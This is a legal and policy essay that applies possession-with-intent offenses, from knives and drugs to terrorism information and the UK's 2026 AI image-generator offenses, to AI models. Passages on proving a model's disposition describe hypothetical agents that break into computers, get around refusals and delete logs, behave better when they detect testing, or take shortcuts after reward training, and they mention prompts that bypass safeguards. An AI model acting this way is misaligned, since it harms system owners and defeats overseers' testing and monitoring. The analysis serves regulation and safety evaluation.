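Keeping a kitchen knife at home is lawful, even if its owner plans to stab a neighbor with it. Section 28 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* closes this gap by making it an offense to possess a blade or offensive weapon, in public or in private, with intent to use unlawful violence, make people fear violence, cause serious damage to property, or help another person do any of these things. The maximum sentence is seven years, up from four in the original bill. The section was not yet in force in late July 2026.

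The Home Office factsheet *Crime and Policing Bill* (2025) explains that the offense is for people whom the police intercept before they can attack. But it may be hard to prove what such a person was planning. According to *Inspection of the CPS's approach to knife crime* (2026), England and Wales have around sixteen knife offenses, yet most prosecutions between April 2024 and July 2025 were for simple possession, and far fewer were for offenses covering more serious conduct. This may be partly because serious conduct is rarer, but simple possession is also much easier to prove.

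The same legislation lets police who are lawfully inside a home seize a knife if they have reasonable grounds to suspect that someone will use it for violence. The owner can ask a magistrates' court to return it. Police can therefore take the knife on suspicion, but a conviction requires proof of intent. Ferzan draws a similar distinction between stopping someone and punishing him. An AI regulator could likewise suspend a customer's access on reasonable suspicion.

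### How quantity and packaging prove intent

U.S. federal law punishes drug possession with intent to distribute more severely than simple possession. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *Controlled substance possession with intent to distribute*, requires that the defendant knowingly possessed the drug and intended to deliver it to another person, whether or not for money. Nobody can observe intent directly, so prosecutors infer it from what police find. Any measurable amount of the drug is enough for the offense, and quantity matters mainly as evidence of intent.

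In a 2019 Tenth Circuit case, the defendant had 54 grams of methamphetamine, and an expert testified that a personal supply wouldn't exceed 10 grams. The defendant offered no evidence that he used the drug, and the jury convicted him. In a 2020 Fifth Circuit case, police also found packaging, digital scales, drug ledgers and more than $9,000 in cash.

Packaging can help show intent to sell when the quantity is ambiguous. The UNC School of Government's *Smith's Criminal Case Compendium* describes a North Carolina driver who argued that 84.8 grams of marijuana was too little to show that he meant to sell it. The court pointed to the several containers holding the drug and to the sandwich bags and scales in his car.

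The amount of a drug someone possesses doesn't always show that they intended to distribute it. In 1970 the Supreme Court held that 14.68 grams of a cocaine and sugar mixture was too little to show distribution. The Fifth Circuit cited that ruling in 2007 to support the rule that a small amount consistent with personal use does not by itself prove intent to distribute. Even a large amount doesn't require jurors to convict. In the Fourth Circuit case *United States v. Stoddard* (1990), the trial judge told jurors that they could infer intent from purity, quantity, price and packaging but didn't have to.

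To infer intent from quantity, a jury has to know how much an ordinary user keeps. Without the figure of 10 grams, it couldn't tell whether 54 grams suggested an intent to sell. The number of copies of an AI model someone has is too weak a clue to be used this way, but the equivalents of the scales and ledgers are more useful. If a man has a model on his laptop, a list of hospital networks, and records showing that he retrained the model on ransomware, a jury could reasonably infer that he was planning to attack hospitals.

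### Biological agents that nobody can justify

In 2001 Congress added subsection (b) to the federal biological weapons statute, 18 U.S.C. § 175. The subsection makes it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to knowingly possess a biological agent, toxin or delivery system "of a type or in a quantity" that isn't reasonably justified, under the circumstances, by protective, research or other peaceful purposes. The wording adapts the general purpose criterion of the Biological Weapons Convention to individuals.

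In a drug case, quantity is evidence of intent. Under section 175(b), the lack of a good reason for the type or quantity of a biological agent is part of the crime, and the prosecutor needn't prove that the defendant planned to hurt anyone. This makes the section stricter than a law on possession with intent, but it is looser than a complete ban because a hospital laboratory can justify holding dangerous germs. Holding an agent for use as a weapon is a separate offense that can carry a life sentence.

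It can be difficult to decide what counts as a justification. In 2004 Steve Kurtz, an art professor in Buffalo, called an ambulance when his wife died of heart failure. The responders noticed laboratory equipment and dishes of bacteria, which he used in art about biotechnology. Federal agents investigated him under the biological weapons statute, although the bacteria were generally considered harmless. The grand jury charged him only with mail and wire fraud over how he had obtained them. His purpose was peaceful but unusual, and a judge did not dismiss the case until 2008.

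Britain has adopted a similar idea for SIM farms, which are much less dangerous. These devices hold many SIM cards, and fraudsters use them to send scam messages in bulk. The government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lists a ban on possessing or supplying them "with no legitimate purpose".

A test of justification would suit a narrow AI model better than a general one. A private individual would struggle to explain why he needs a model specialized in making viruses more contagious, but almost anyone can give a good reason for having a general model with the same capability, because it is also useful for ordinary tasks such as accounting.

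### Hacking tools

Security testers and criminals use many of the same programs, so a ban based on what a program can do would catch both. The Budapest Convention, a treaty on computer crime that opened for signature in 2001, requires its parties to punish certain dealings in hacking tools, though they may opt out of much of this requirement. According to the convention's explanatory report, its drafters rejected covering only programs designed exclusively for crime because that would make offenses too hard to prove. They also rejected covering every program a criminal might use. They settled on programs designed or adapted *primarily* for crime, and stated that authorized testing is not an offense.

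| Law | Which programs | State of mind |
|---|---|---|
| Budapest Convention, Article 6 | Those designed or adapted primarily for computer crime | Intent that somebody use the program for such a crime |
| Britain's Computer Misuse Act, section 3A | Any | Intent to commit or assist a computer crime; for a supplier, believing such use likely is enough |
| German Criminal Code, section 202c | Those whose purpose is spying on or intercepting data | Intent to prepare such an offense |

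When section 202c took effect in 2007, some German developers stopped distributing security tools or moved their projects abroad. The director of a security firm and a university lecturer were among those who filed complaints with the Federal Constitutional Court.

In May 2009 the court declined to hear their complaints because it concluded that the law didn't threaten their work. A program falls under section 202c only if somebody developed or modified it with the intention of committing these offenses, and that intention must be outwardly visible, for instance in the program's design or in how its maker advertises it. Being suitable for crime, even especially suitable, isn't enough. The court recognized that the director also tested clients' systems with malicious programs, but he had his clients' permission, so he wasn't preparing a crime.

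The ruling left the statute in force but protected dual-use tools by reading it narrowly. On the same reading, a general-purpose model that is excellent at finding software flaws would be lawful, but a copy that someone had retrained to steal passwords and advertised to criminals would not be.

The British supply offense could reach further. A company that publishes a capable model may hope that defenders will use it and still believe that some criminals will too. If "likely to be used" for crime meant likely to be used by anyone, the publisher of every popular security tool would risk prosecution. The Crown Prosecution Service therefore tells prosecutors to consider whether a tool has wide legitimate use and whether it is sold through legitimate channels. This test is sensible for a network scanner, but for an AI model it means that having many honest users can protect a publisher who has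 good reason to expect serious misuse.

The British offense covers obtaining a program, while the German one covers acquiring it or giving others access to it. Neither clearly covers someone who only rents time on a model. To cover renters, a legislature could ban getting access to a model with intent to commit a computer crime.

### Why a model's propensity is not anyone's intent

A model's capability corresponds reasonably well to the thing held in a possession offense, since a developer with a model that can break into networks holds something like an intrusion program. The model's propensity is more like a pistol's tendency to go off when dropped than like intent, because it belongs to the model, while the intent in every offense above belongs to the holder.

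A person's intent can easily differ from their model's disposition. A careful developer might want only a good programming assistant and end up with a model that breaks into someone's computer to finish its task in one session out of 10,000. A criminal might want to attack a hospital and own a model that nearly always refuses to help. A law on possession with intent would convict the criminal and acquit the developer, even though the criminal's model is fairly safe and the developer's is not.

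Intent and propensity also need different kinds of proof. A single message can prove that a man planned one burglary, but a propensity is a rate, and one session with a model is very little evidence about a rate of one in 10,000.

A developer that knows how often its model breaks into computers, and runs it anyway, seems reckless or negligent rather than guilty of intending the intrusions. A prosecutor might argue for intent by citing *R v Woollin* (1998), in which the House of Lords held that a jury may find that a defendant intended serious injury if it was a virtually certain result of his act and he knew that. If the model breaks into computers once in 10,000 sessions, a developer that runs a million sessions should expect about 100 intrusions, and the chance of none is practically zero. But a car maker that sells a million cars also knows that some of them will kill people, and selling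 them is not considered murder. How serious the developer's fault is should depend on what it could have done to lower the rate.

### Why the law doesn't punish tendencies in people

A California law of the 1950s made it a crime to "be addicted to the use of narcotics", punishable by at least 90 days in jail. A Los Angeles police officer arrested Lawrence Robinson after seeing needle marks on his arms. The judge told the jury that it could convict him for being an addict, even without proof that he had used drugs in the city. In *Robinson v. California* (1962), the US Supreme Court overturned the conviction as cruel and unusual punishment. Justice Stewart compared addiction to an illness, and wrote that even one day in prison would be too much punishment for having a common cold.

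The ruling protects people from punishment for a condition, but not for acts that the condition makes more likely. Six years later, in *Powell v. Texas*, the Court upheld an alcoholic's conviction for public drunkenness because he was punished for going out while drunk, not for being an alcoholic.

The EU's AI Act applies a related principle when it bans the use of AI to predict whether a person will commit a crime based *solely* on profiling or an assessment of their personality. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban reflects the idea that the law should judge people on their actual behavior, and connects this to the presumption of innocence. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment based on verifiable facts about a crime.

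Several reasons lie behind these rules, and they carry over to software very unevenly.

- **Choice.** A man with a violent temper can decide not to hit anyone, and punishing him in advance denies him that decision. A developer doesn't owe its model a chance to reform before correcting it.
- **Suffering.** Prison harms the person in it. Withdrawing a model harms its users and its owner, and as far as anyone knows it doesn't harm the model. Evidence that models can suffer would weaken this point.
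- **Error.** Predictions about people are often wrong. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that investigators found that OxRec, a tool the Dutch probation service used about 44,000 times a year, misjudged the risk of reoffending in a quarter of cases. Predictions about models can be wrong too, but a tester can put copies of a model in the same situation thousands of times, which nobody can do with a person.
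- **Intrusion.** To learn a person's tendencies, the state would have to pry into his private life. A regulator can examine a model without doing that, provided it doesn't read users' conversations.

So the objection to punishing tendencies does little to protect a model, but it still protects the model's engineers. A court shouldn't jail them for the model's disposition unless they knew about it and could have acted.

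Even with people, the law sometimes acts on dangerous tendencies, as long as it doesn't classify the result as punishment. Justice Stewart accepted that a state could require addicts to undergo treatment. In *Kansas v. Hendricks* (1997), the Court allowed the state to keep a man confined after his prison term because he had a long record of molesting children and a mental abnormality that made him likely to do it again. Critics reasonably object that being locked up feels much the same whatever the state calls it. That objection doesn't obviously apply to software, so ordering a developer to retrain or withdraw a model is much easier to defend than confining Hendricks.

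### What could prove a disposition

The closest equivalent to the 54 grams is a rate of misconduct over many test runs, compared with a rate that regulators consider tolerable. A count of incidents, such as the nineteen that the UK's AI Security Institute recorded, isn't enough, because estimating a propensity also requires knowing how many opportunities the agents had.

Clean results prove less than they seem to. If a model misbehaves with probability $p$ in each run, the chance of seeing nothing wrong in $n$ independent runs is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives

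$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 3,000 clean runs, a tester can be 95% confident that the intrusion rate is below about one in 1,000. If customers run a million sessions, up to about 1,000 intrusions would still be consistent with the test. Ruling out a rate above one in a million with the same confidence would take about three million clean runs.

Details of a run can be evidence of intent, as packaging is in a drug case. An agent that enters the wrong server once may have misread an address, but a mistake is a much less likely explanation if the agent is refused access, finds a way around the refusal and then deletes the log. Training records can also be evidence, as a dealer's ledger is. If the developer rewarded the model for finishing tasks and never checked how it did so, a regulator has reason to expect the model to take shortcuts.

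A dealer who knows how courts infer intent can carry fewer than 10 grams at a time. Similarly, a model that can detect testing may behave better during tests than with customers. In that case, even three million clean runs would be weak evidence. Testers can make their scenarios more realistic, and regulators can require developers to report what happens after release, when sessions are real and far more numerous.

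A disposition is also easier to change than a capability. New instructions, different tools or a little further training can make a cautious model reckless. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can test it again after each change. If the developer publishes the weights, a good test result applies only to the version it released.

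## Possessing information useful for terrorism, and what a model knows

Anyone who downloads an AI model also gets what it learned in training, which may include how to make a weapon. In Britain, under section 58 of the *Terrorism Act 2000*, keeping a document that contains such information can be a crime even for someone who has no plan to use it. Section 57 of the Act is closer to a law on possession with intent.

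### What sections 57 and 58 prohibit

| | Section 57 | Section 58 |
|---|---|---|
| What the person has | Any article, such as a rucksack or a hard drive | Information "likely to be useful to a person committing or preparing an act of terrorism" |
| What the prosecutor must prove | Possession, in circumstances that reasonably suggest a purpose connected with terrorism | For possession: control of a document or record containing the information, and knowledge of having it and of the kind of information in it |
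| Defense | The purpose had nothing to do with terrorism | A reasonable excuse |
| Maximum sentence | 15 years, up from 10 since a 2006 Act | 15 years, up from 10 since a 2019 Act |

Section 58 also covers collecting the information or making a record of it. Under section 57, if the article was in the defendant's home, the court may assume that he possessed it unless he proves that he didn't know it was there or had no control over it.

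Both sections require the defendant to "prove" his defense, but under another section of the Act he only has to produce enough evidence to raise the issue. The prosecutor must then disprove the defense beyond reasonable doubt.

### How the courts narrowed the two offenses

A jury convicted Zafar and four other men under section 57 for having computer drives and discs that held extremist literature and messages. Prosecutors said the men planned to train in Pakistan and then fight in Afghanistan, and argued that a connection between the material and the trip was enough to convict them. The Court of Appeal overturned the convictions, as the New Law Journal explains in *R v Zafar and Others, R v K* (2008). Someone can own a book without intending to do anything with it, so section 57 requires a direct connection between the article and a terrorist act. The defendant must intend someone to use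 the article to commit, prepare or instigate terrorism. Keeping propaganda in order to incite a friend to fight could qualify, but the trial judge hadn't told the jury to consider whether the men had that purpose.

On the same day, the same judges decided *K v R* (2008), a Court of Appeal case on section 58 that is usually cited as *R v K*. It concerned a man with a terrorist training manual and two publications that his lawyer described as theology or propaganda. The court held that the information itself must call for an explanation, rejecting the prosecutor's argument that even a London street atlas would fall within section 58 if its owner meant to give it to a terrorist. Other evidence can show what a document is, for instance by explaining a code, but it can't make an innocuous document criminal. The court also held that the document must offer practical help, so section 58 doesn't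 cover one that merely encourages terrorism. A few months later, the court found Samina Malik's conviction unsafe because the jury might have relied on material outside section 58, as the London Criminal Courts Solicitors' Association (LCCSA) notes in *R v Samina Hussain Malik* (2008).

In *R v K*, the Court of Appeal also treated any purpose other than terrorism as a reasonable excuse, even if that purpose was another crime. On that reading, a man with details of the Home Secretary's home security could escape conviction by proving that he only wanted to steal her jewelry. The House of Lords rejected this reading in *R v G; R v J* (2009). It held that an excuse must be objectively reasonable, and that the jury should decide whether it is unless no reasonable jury could accept it. G was a prisoner who said he had collected his material to provoke the prison officers. The Lords held that neither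 that wish nor his mental illness was a reasonable excuse.

Under the Lords' ruling, information is "likely to be useful" if by its nature it would probably give practical help to someone committing or preparing a terrorist act. The test excludes information of general use to anybody, as the Court of Appeal noted in *R v AY* (2010). The holder must know the nature of the information but not every detail, and the prosecutor doesn't have to show that the holder had a terrorist purpose.

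### Cases near the edge

The test is much harder to apply to Adeel Amjad's notebook than to a bomb manual. In it he had written a list of fitness exercises described as "Mujahid minimum training". A jury convicted him under section 58, and the judge gave him a suspended sentence of 12 months, according to the Court of Appeal's judgment in *R v Amjad*. Amjad said a man from a local sports center had given him the routine. Prosecutors pointed to a similar list online whose author had links to terrorism, and Casemine's *Amjad v. REGINA* reports that the court upheld his conviction. That result is hard to reconcile with the street atlas example, because exercises are useful to almost anybody and the list seems to have become criminal mostly because of where similar lists had appeared.

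It is also hard to predict which excuses a jury will accept. AY had downloaded explosives manuals and said he once meant to help Somalis defend themselves against an invasion. The prosecutor wanted the court to rule out that excuse in advance. The court refused, but agreed that the more dangerous the information, the harder it is to find a reasonable excuse for having it.

J, the other defendant in the Lords' case, was Pa Monde Jobe, a Gambian. He pleaded not guilty, then changed his plea to guilty. He withdrew the guilty plea when *R v K* seemed to give him a defense, and pleaded guilty again after the Lords removed that defense. He complained to the European Court of Human Rights that nobody could know in advance what counted as a reasonable excuse. In *Jobe v. the United Kingdom* (2011), the court rejected the complaint, partly because any new offense is somewhat uncertain until courts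 have interpreted it.

The House of Lords took some comfort from the rule that no section 58 case can begin without the consent of the Director of Public Prosecutions. But that rule doesn't help a curious person work out what he may lawfully keep. Dinesson (2022), in *(Un)reasonable excuses*, argues for reforming section 58, with particular attention to autistic defendants. She compares a section 58 case with *R v Copeland* (2020), in which the Supreme Court held that a man's wish to experiment for his own education could be a lawful object for possessing explosives. Curiosity might therefore excuse possessing an explosive even though a jury could decide that it doesn't excuse possessing the instructions.

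### Viewing information online

Someone who streamed a bomb-making video in 2018 might have committed no offense, because he neither recorded it nor kept a copy. The 2019 Act closed this gap by criminalizing viewing or otherwise accessing the information online. The government's first draft required three or more viewings, but the version Parliament passed requires only one. The Act lists reasonable excuses: journalism, academic research, and having no reason to believe the document contained such information. The Home Office's circular 004/2019 says the list isn't complete and that very little evidence is needed to raise the defense.

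Section 58 probably covers a person who asks a chatbot for an attack manual and gets one. The answer looks like a document accessed over the internet, and a saved conversation is an electronic record. It shouldn't matter that the document didn't exist until he asked for it. If he runs the model on his own computer, he isn't using the internet, but he has arguably made a record by prompting the model and saving the answer. None of this makes it a crime to possess the model.

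### The United States and France draw the line later

American federal law has no general equivalent of section 58. 18 U.S.C. 842(p), which Congress passed in 1999, makes it a crime to teach someone to make or use an explosive, a destructive device or a weapon of mass destruction, or to distribute information about doing so. The law applies only if the speaker intends that somebody use the information for a federal crime of violence, or knows that the particular person receiving it intends to use it that way. The maximum sentence is 20 years. A person who only reads or keeps a manual doesn't break this law. Sherman Austin, who ran an anarchist website, got a year in prison in 2003 after pleading guilty to distributing bomb-making information with the intent that it be used for a federal crime of violence.

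Free speech is the main reason for the difference. A 1997 Justice Department report concluded that the First Amendment protects much publication of bomb-making information, and that a narrower law that depended on intent or knowledge would be more likely to be constitutional.

The American offense fits AI poorly. Suppose a user tells a chatbot that he wants to blow up a courthouse, and it gives him instructions. A human teacher who did this would be guilty, because he knew the student's plan. But the chatbot isn't a person who can commit the offense, and perhaps nobody at the company read the conversation. If the company's monitoring system flagged the user and an employee left his account open, the company might know about his plan, but a prosecutor would still have to show that it distributed something to him afterward.

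In June 2016, France made it a crime to habitually consult websites that incited or glorified terrorism and showed killings, punishable by up to two years in prison and a €30,000 fine. The Constitutional Council struck down the law on February 10, 2017. It reasoned that the authorities already had extensive powers to investigate and prosecute people preparing attacks, and that the offense didn't require any intention to commit one. The law exempted people who read in good faith, but the council found this exemption unclear.

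Parliament passed a new version the same month. It applied only to readers who had no legitimate reason and showed that they shared the ideology. The council struck it down on December 15, 2017, because agreeing with an ideology doesn't prove that someone wants to commit a terrorist act.

The council's objection to punishing readers who intend no violence seems to apply to section 58 as well, though these decisions do not address that section directly. The French sites carried propaganda, which *R v K* excludes from section 58, and a practical manual is more dangerous to possess. A French law against possessing an AI model would presumably have to answer a similar objection, though a model that can act on instructions does more than provide information.

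### Are a model's weights a record?

Section 58 defines a record as including an electronic record, and a file of model weights is electronic. Nobody could read a manual by opening the file, but the same is true of an encrypted copy of a manual, which is surely still a record. Whether the weights contain the text matters more, and sometimes they seem to. Cooper and colleagues found in 2025 that one of Meta's open-weight models, Llama 3.1 70B, had memorized about 42% of the first Harry Potter book well enough to reproduce short passages from it at least half the time.

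Courts have disagreed about a similar problem in copyright law. In November 2025 a court in Munich held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics they had memorized. In the same month the High Court in London held that an image generator's weights were not an infringing copy of the photographs used to train it, because they didn't store those photographs. The judge later let Getty Images, which had brought the case, appeal on that point. The two cases involved different laws and different evidence of memorization, so both results could be right.

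One useful test of whether a model's weights are a record of a forbidden manual is how much of the manual the user has to supply. If a short request makes the model print it word for word, it seems fair to call the weights a record. The argument is weaker if the user has to type in most of the manual to get the rest, and weakest if the model derives a method that never appeared in its training data. A chemistry graduate can sometimes do the same, and nobody would call her brain a document. A law against holding records would therefore miss a dangerous ability that a red line on capabilities would cover.

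If the weights are a record, a developer would have a weak defense in arguing that a general-purpose model is of general use to anybody, because a memory stick with 10,000 harmless files and one bomb manual still contains a bomb manual. Lack of knowledge would be a better defense, since the offense requires the holder to know what kind of information he has. Most people who download a model know nothing about its worst contents, but a developer whose own testers have extracted a manual does know, and it would need a reasonable excuse. Safety research might qualify. Selling a chatbot is not on the statutory list of excuses, so a jury would have to decide whether it counts.

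A model trained only on attack manuals is an easier case, and so is a terrorist who keeps an ordinary model to plan a bombing. Section 57 could cover the terrorist whether or not the model counts as a record, because the model is an article and he intends to use it for terrorism.

Jonathan Hall, the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, reports to ministers on how these laws work. In January 2024 he described talking to chatbots on the website Character.AI, including one that posed as a leader of Islamic State and tried to recruit him. He pointed out that only humans can commit terrorism offenses and that it was hard to say who was legally responsible for what the chatbot wrote. In his annual report published in 2025, he recommended that the government consider making it an offense to create or possess a computer program designed to stir up hatred on grounds of race, religion or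 sexuality. Because this offense would depend on the program's purpose, it would cover a chatbot built as a recruiter but not a general-purpose model that happens to contain bomb-making information.

### How useful is what a model knows?

The best test so far of whether models help beginners with dangerous biology is a randomized trial by Hong and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The best language models beat experts on written tests of laboratory knowledge, but those tests don't show whether a beginner can get that knowledge from a model and use it in the lab. Earlier hands-on studies were short or had ten participants or fewer. Hong and colleagues gave 153 novices a series of laboratory tasks that stood in for steps in working with a virus. Half could use mid-2025 AI models and the internet, and the rest could use only the internet.

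In the AI group, 5.2% (four people) completed the core series of tasks, compared with 6.6% (five people) in the internet group. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group. None of these differences was statistically significant.

The trial is good evidence that these models didn't turn most beginners into competent virologists, but weak evidence that they made no difference. So few people finished that a rough 95% confidence interval for the effect on completion runs from a fall of about nine percentage points to a rise of about six, and a rise of six points would nearly double the rate. The participants were novices, so the trial didn't measure how much the models would help a trained biologist. Developers have also released much stronger models since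 then.

None of this would help a defendant under section 58. The trial measured how much a model adds to what people can find online, while the legal test is whether the information would give practical help at all. Possessing a bomb manual is no less illegal if a search engine can find another one or if most readers would fail to follow it. But the added help is what matters when a legislature decides whether to ban a model, because a ban prevents little harm if people can get the same help online.

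### Taking the knowledge out

A developer might avoid the problem by making sure the model never learns the dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, after removing biology documents that could help someone make a weapon from the training data. The filtered models knew much less about the subject, and their other abilities didn't noticeably suffer. Filtering took less than 1% of the total computation.

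The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on text about biological threats. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, on 300 million tokens (word fragments). Safeguards that developers add after training were more than ten times as easy to undo. This is encouraging for open-weight models, because developers can decide what a model learns before they publish it, even though they can't stop people from retraining it afterward.

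The main weakness of filtering is that a filtered model can still use dangerous information if somebody supplies it, for example by connecting the model to a search engine. These were also small models, and a larger one might work out some of the missing facts from ordinary biology. Filtering looks less promising against hacking, since much of that skill comes from knowing how to program. Filtering out biological information would also deprive vaccine researchers of knowledge they need, unless developers kept an unfiltered model for them under license.

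Filtering is attractive to a legislature because an inspector can check it without eliciting anything from the model, by examining the training data and the filter before training begins. A rule could then require developers to exclude specified material, and punish those who fail to, without deciding whether weights are a record. A user who later gives a filtered model a weapons manual would already have a document that section 58 covers.

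## The British offenses of possessing and making AI image generators

Britain's newest AI offenses, in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, apply to a "thing" made for producing certain images. The Act defines a thing to include a program, information in electronic form and a service, so a court can apply the offenses without deciding whether a model's weights are a record. Section 72 covers generators of child sexual abuse images, and section 99 covers generators of fake intimate images, such as the "nudification" apps that undress a person in a photograph. It is a crime to possess a generator of child sexual abuse images, but people may possess a nudification app as long as they don't make, adapt or supply one.

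### Why Parliament banned the models as well as the images

British law already banned making, possessing or sharing child sexual abuse images, including AI-generated ones, but it did not ban possessing or selling a model built to produce them. According to the Home Office's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, offenders train an ordinary image model further on abuse images or on pictures of a particular child, then sell the result. A seller might have such a model without having any illegal images. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a charity that tracks this material, found a web page with links to models that could reproduce the likenesses of 128 named victims.

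The factsheet also reports that the IWF identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, a rise of 26,385%, which implies about 13 the year before. The IWF has since found more AI abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. These figures probably depend in part on how hard analysts looked, and they don't show how many of the images came from specially trained models. A ban on those models will do little about images that offenders get from ordinary ones.

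Since 2015 it has been a crime to possess a manual on abusing children, and section 75 of the Act extends that offense to guidance on creating abuse images. In 2023 the charity found offenders sharing a guide to building models from collections of such images.

### The two offenses side by side

| | Section 72: child sexual abuse images | Section 99: fake intimate images |
|---|---|---|
| Banned acts | Making, adapting, possessing, supplying or offering to supply a generator | Making, adapting, supplying or offering to supply a generator |
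| Test of purpose | Somebody made or adapted the thing for creating such images, or for helping to create them | A reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think the defendant made, adapted or supplied the thing for that use |
| Unsolicited receipt | A defense to possession, if the person didn't keep the generator for an unreasonable time | No such defense, since possession is lawful |
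| No knowledge and no cause to suspect | A defense to possession and supply | No such defense |
| All reasonable steps to prevent misuse | No such defense | A defense |
| Work on crime prevention, or for the intelligence agencies or Ofcom, the communications regulator | A defense | A defense |
| Maximum sentence | Five years | Three years |
| Where it applies | England and Wales, with matching offenses for Scotland and Northern Ireland | England and Wales |

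Section 72 uses the "made" and "adapted" categories from the law on offensive weapons but leaves out ordinary things that a person keeps with a harmful intent. So a man who downloads an ordinary image model, planning to make abuse images with it, doesn't commit this offense, although making such an image is a separate offense. Somebody who keeps a generator specially trained to make abuse images is guilty even if he never intends to run it.

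The defendant has to prove the defenses. Someone who receives a generator in a group chat must show that he hadn't asked for it and that he got rid of it within a reasonable time. The Act leaves the court to decide what is reasonable. If he says he didn't know what the file was, he must also show that he had no cause to suspect. This is stricter than the American rule for machine guns, under which an owner who honestly didn't know that his gun was a machine gun is not guilty, even if a more careful owner would have noticed. The British rule seems fair enough when the file's name makes its purpose obvious, but rather harsh on someone who downloaded a thousand models in bulk without checking what each one was.

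The rest of the law on these images suggests why Parliament left possession out of section 99. Section 112 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lists possessing indecent images of children as an offense, but for fake intimate images of adults it lists only creating, requesting and sharing them. It would be odd to imprison someone for keeping a tool if he could lawfully keep the pictures it makes. Adults can also consent to fake intimate images of themselves, so a generator has some lawful use.

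Using the app on someone without their consent is a crime, which narrows the gap. Mondaq's *AI‑Generated Indecent Images* describes this offense, which carries an unlimited fine, and Digital Policy Alert's *Provisions regarding intimate image-related offences in Data (Use and Access) Act* gives its starting date as February 6, 2026. For images of adults, then, the law punishes supplying the tool and using it without consent, but not possessing it. A police officer who finds only the app on a teenager's phone cannot charge the teenager. This avoids some of the unfairness of possession offenses, but it means waiting until there is a victim.

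### Companies, directors and hosting sites

Both offenses apply to companies as well as individuals, as Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime* (2026) points out. If a company commits either offense, a director or manager who consented to it or connived at it is guilty too, but carelessness isn't enough. Section 250 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* also makes a company guilty of almost any crime that a senior manager commits while acting within the scope of their authority. If a chief executive commits an offense by ordering a nudification app, the company could therefore be guilty too.

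These rules protect an employee who had nothing to do with the app, but not the engineer who built it, because the offense of making a generator applies to anyone.

The law is more lenient toward websites where people share models. If a user uploads a generator, the site commits no offense as long as it didn't know what the file was at the time of upload and removes it promptly once it knows. A site can keep this protection despite strong suspicions, whereas a private person loses his defense under section 72 if he merely had cause to suspect. This leniency is understandable for a site with millions of files, but it gives the site little reason to check them. The protection covers only what users upload on their own account, so a developer can't use it for its own model.

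### A general-purpose model that can do it anyway

Many image models could probably produce child abuse images without safeguards, because they learned what children and naked adults look like. The Home Office says in its factsheet that section 72 "will not criminalise AI developers" and is for offenders who optimize models for this use. The section's wording mostly supports that, because a developer who wanted an art tool didn't make it *for* creating abuse images.

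A factsheet doesn't bind a court, though, and the section has no qualifier such as "primarily" or "solely", unlike the Budapest Convention's provision on hacking tools. Suppose a company trains a model for lawful adult pornography, and its own testers report that users can easily get images of children from it. Although the company now knows this, it probably commits no offense under section 72 by continuing to sell the model, because it didn't make the model for that purpose. A prosecutor would have a better case if the company had kept abuse images in the training data because they improved sales.

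The section may cover something as small as a prompt that bypasses an ordinary model's safeguards, or an add-on file that adjusts the model's output. Both are information in electronic form, and either seems to fit the definition of a generator by itself if its author wrote it to help people create abuse images. The prompt would then be illegal even though the model remained lawful. This is sensible, because the person who wrote the prompt is the one with the criminal purpose.

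Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* is harder on general-purpose developers, because it doesn't depend on their stated intentions. Three hypothetical companies illustrate this.

- One sells a photo editor with a button marked "remove clothes". A reasonable person would see what it is for, whatever the terms of service say.
- Another sells an image model with good filters, and a few determined users get around them. A reasonable person probably wouldn't think that the company supplies it for making intimate images.
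- A third sells an unfiltered model for "creative work", and its logs show that a tenth of all requests are to undress someone. A jury could go either way.

If the jury decides against the third company, the company can still avoid conviction by proving that it took all reasonable steps to prevent images without consent. That would be hard to prove, because it added no filter. The defense makes section 99 resemble a duty to install safeguards, which applies once a product looks enough like a nudification tool. The defense also matters to a company that makes an app for adults who want such pictures of themselves, because the definition of a generator covers images made with the person's consent. That company would need something like an identity check to be safe.

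It is hard to say what counts as a reasonable step for open-weight developers. Because users can remove safeguards, a prosecutor might argue that the only effective precaution was not to publish the weights. A developer might reply that it had filtered sexual images out of the training data, which seems a good answer if the filtering worked.

Neither section prohibits a model merely for being able to produce the forbidden images. That is more tolerable here than it would be for biological weapons, where punishing the user afterward comes too late. If someone makes an abuse image with an ordinary model, they have committed a crime that police can investigate, and the harm, though terrible for the victim, doesn't spread by itself.

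Section 248 separately lets ministers amend the Online Safety Act, which regulates social media and search engines, to put duties on AI services that can generate illegal content. By December 31, 2026, ministers must either put draft regulations before Parliament or report on their progress. These duties could cover a general-purpose chatbot that was never made for abuse, and its developer would not be treated as a sex offender.

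### When checking a model is a crime

A developer testing whether its model can produce child abuse images has to prompt it for one. If the model produces one, the developer has created an illegal image, and the employee who typed the prompt may have committed a serious offense. A more thorough tester would retrain a copy of the model to see how easily an offender could do the same. Once section 72 is in force, this retraining might count as adapting a thing to create abuse images.

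The exemption has to come from the state, because no private party can give permission for a child abuse image as a hospital can for an attack on its own network.

The Home Office's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) describes companies as "legally blocked" from testing for such images or facing significant legal risk if they try, which left them unable to tell when their safeguards had failed. The bill at first let ministers authorize tests only to investigate generators of child abuse images. In November 2025 the government proposed a wider power. It would also cover extreme pornography, intimate images without consent and text such as advice on grooming, as the Home Office minister Hanson (2025), in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, explained. Parliament passed this version as sections 111 and 112. It works in stages:

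1. The Secretary of State drafts regulations, and both Houses of Parliament must approve them.
2. The Secretary of State then authorizes particular people or organizations to test. The regulations may allow conditions and fees, and may let the Secretary of State suspend or withdraw an authorization.
3. An authorized tester who creates a forbidden image or holds a generator in the course of testing has whatever defenses the regulations provide.
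4. The regulations may make it a crime, punishable by a fine, to break the conditions.

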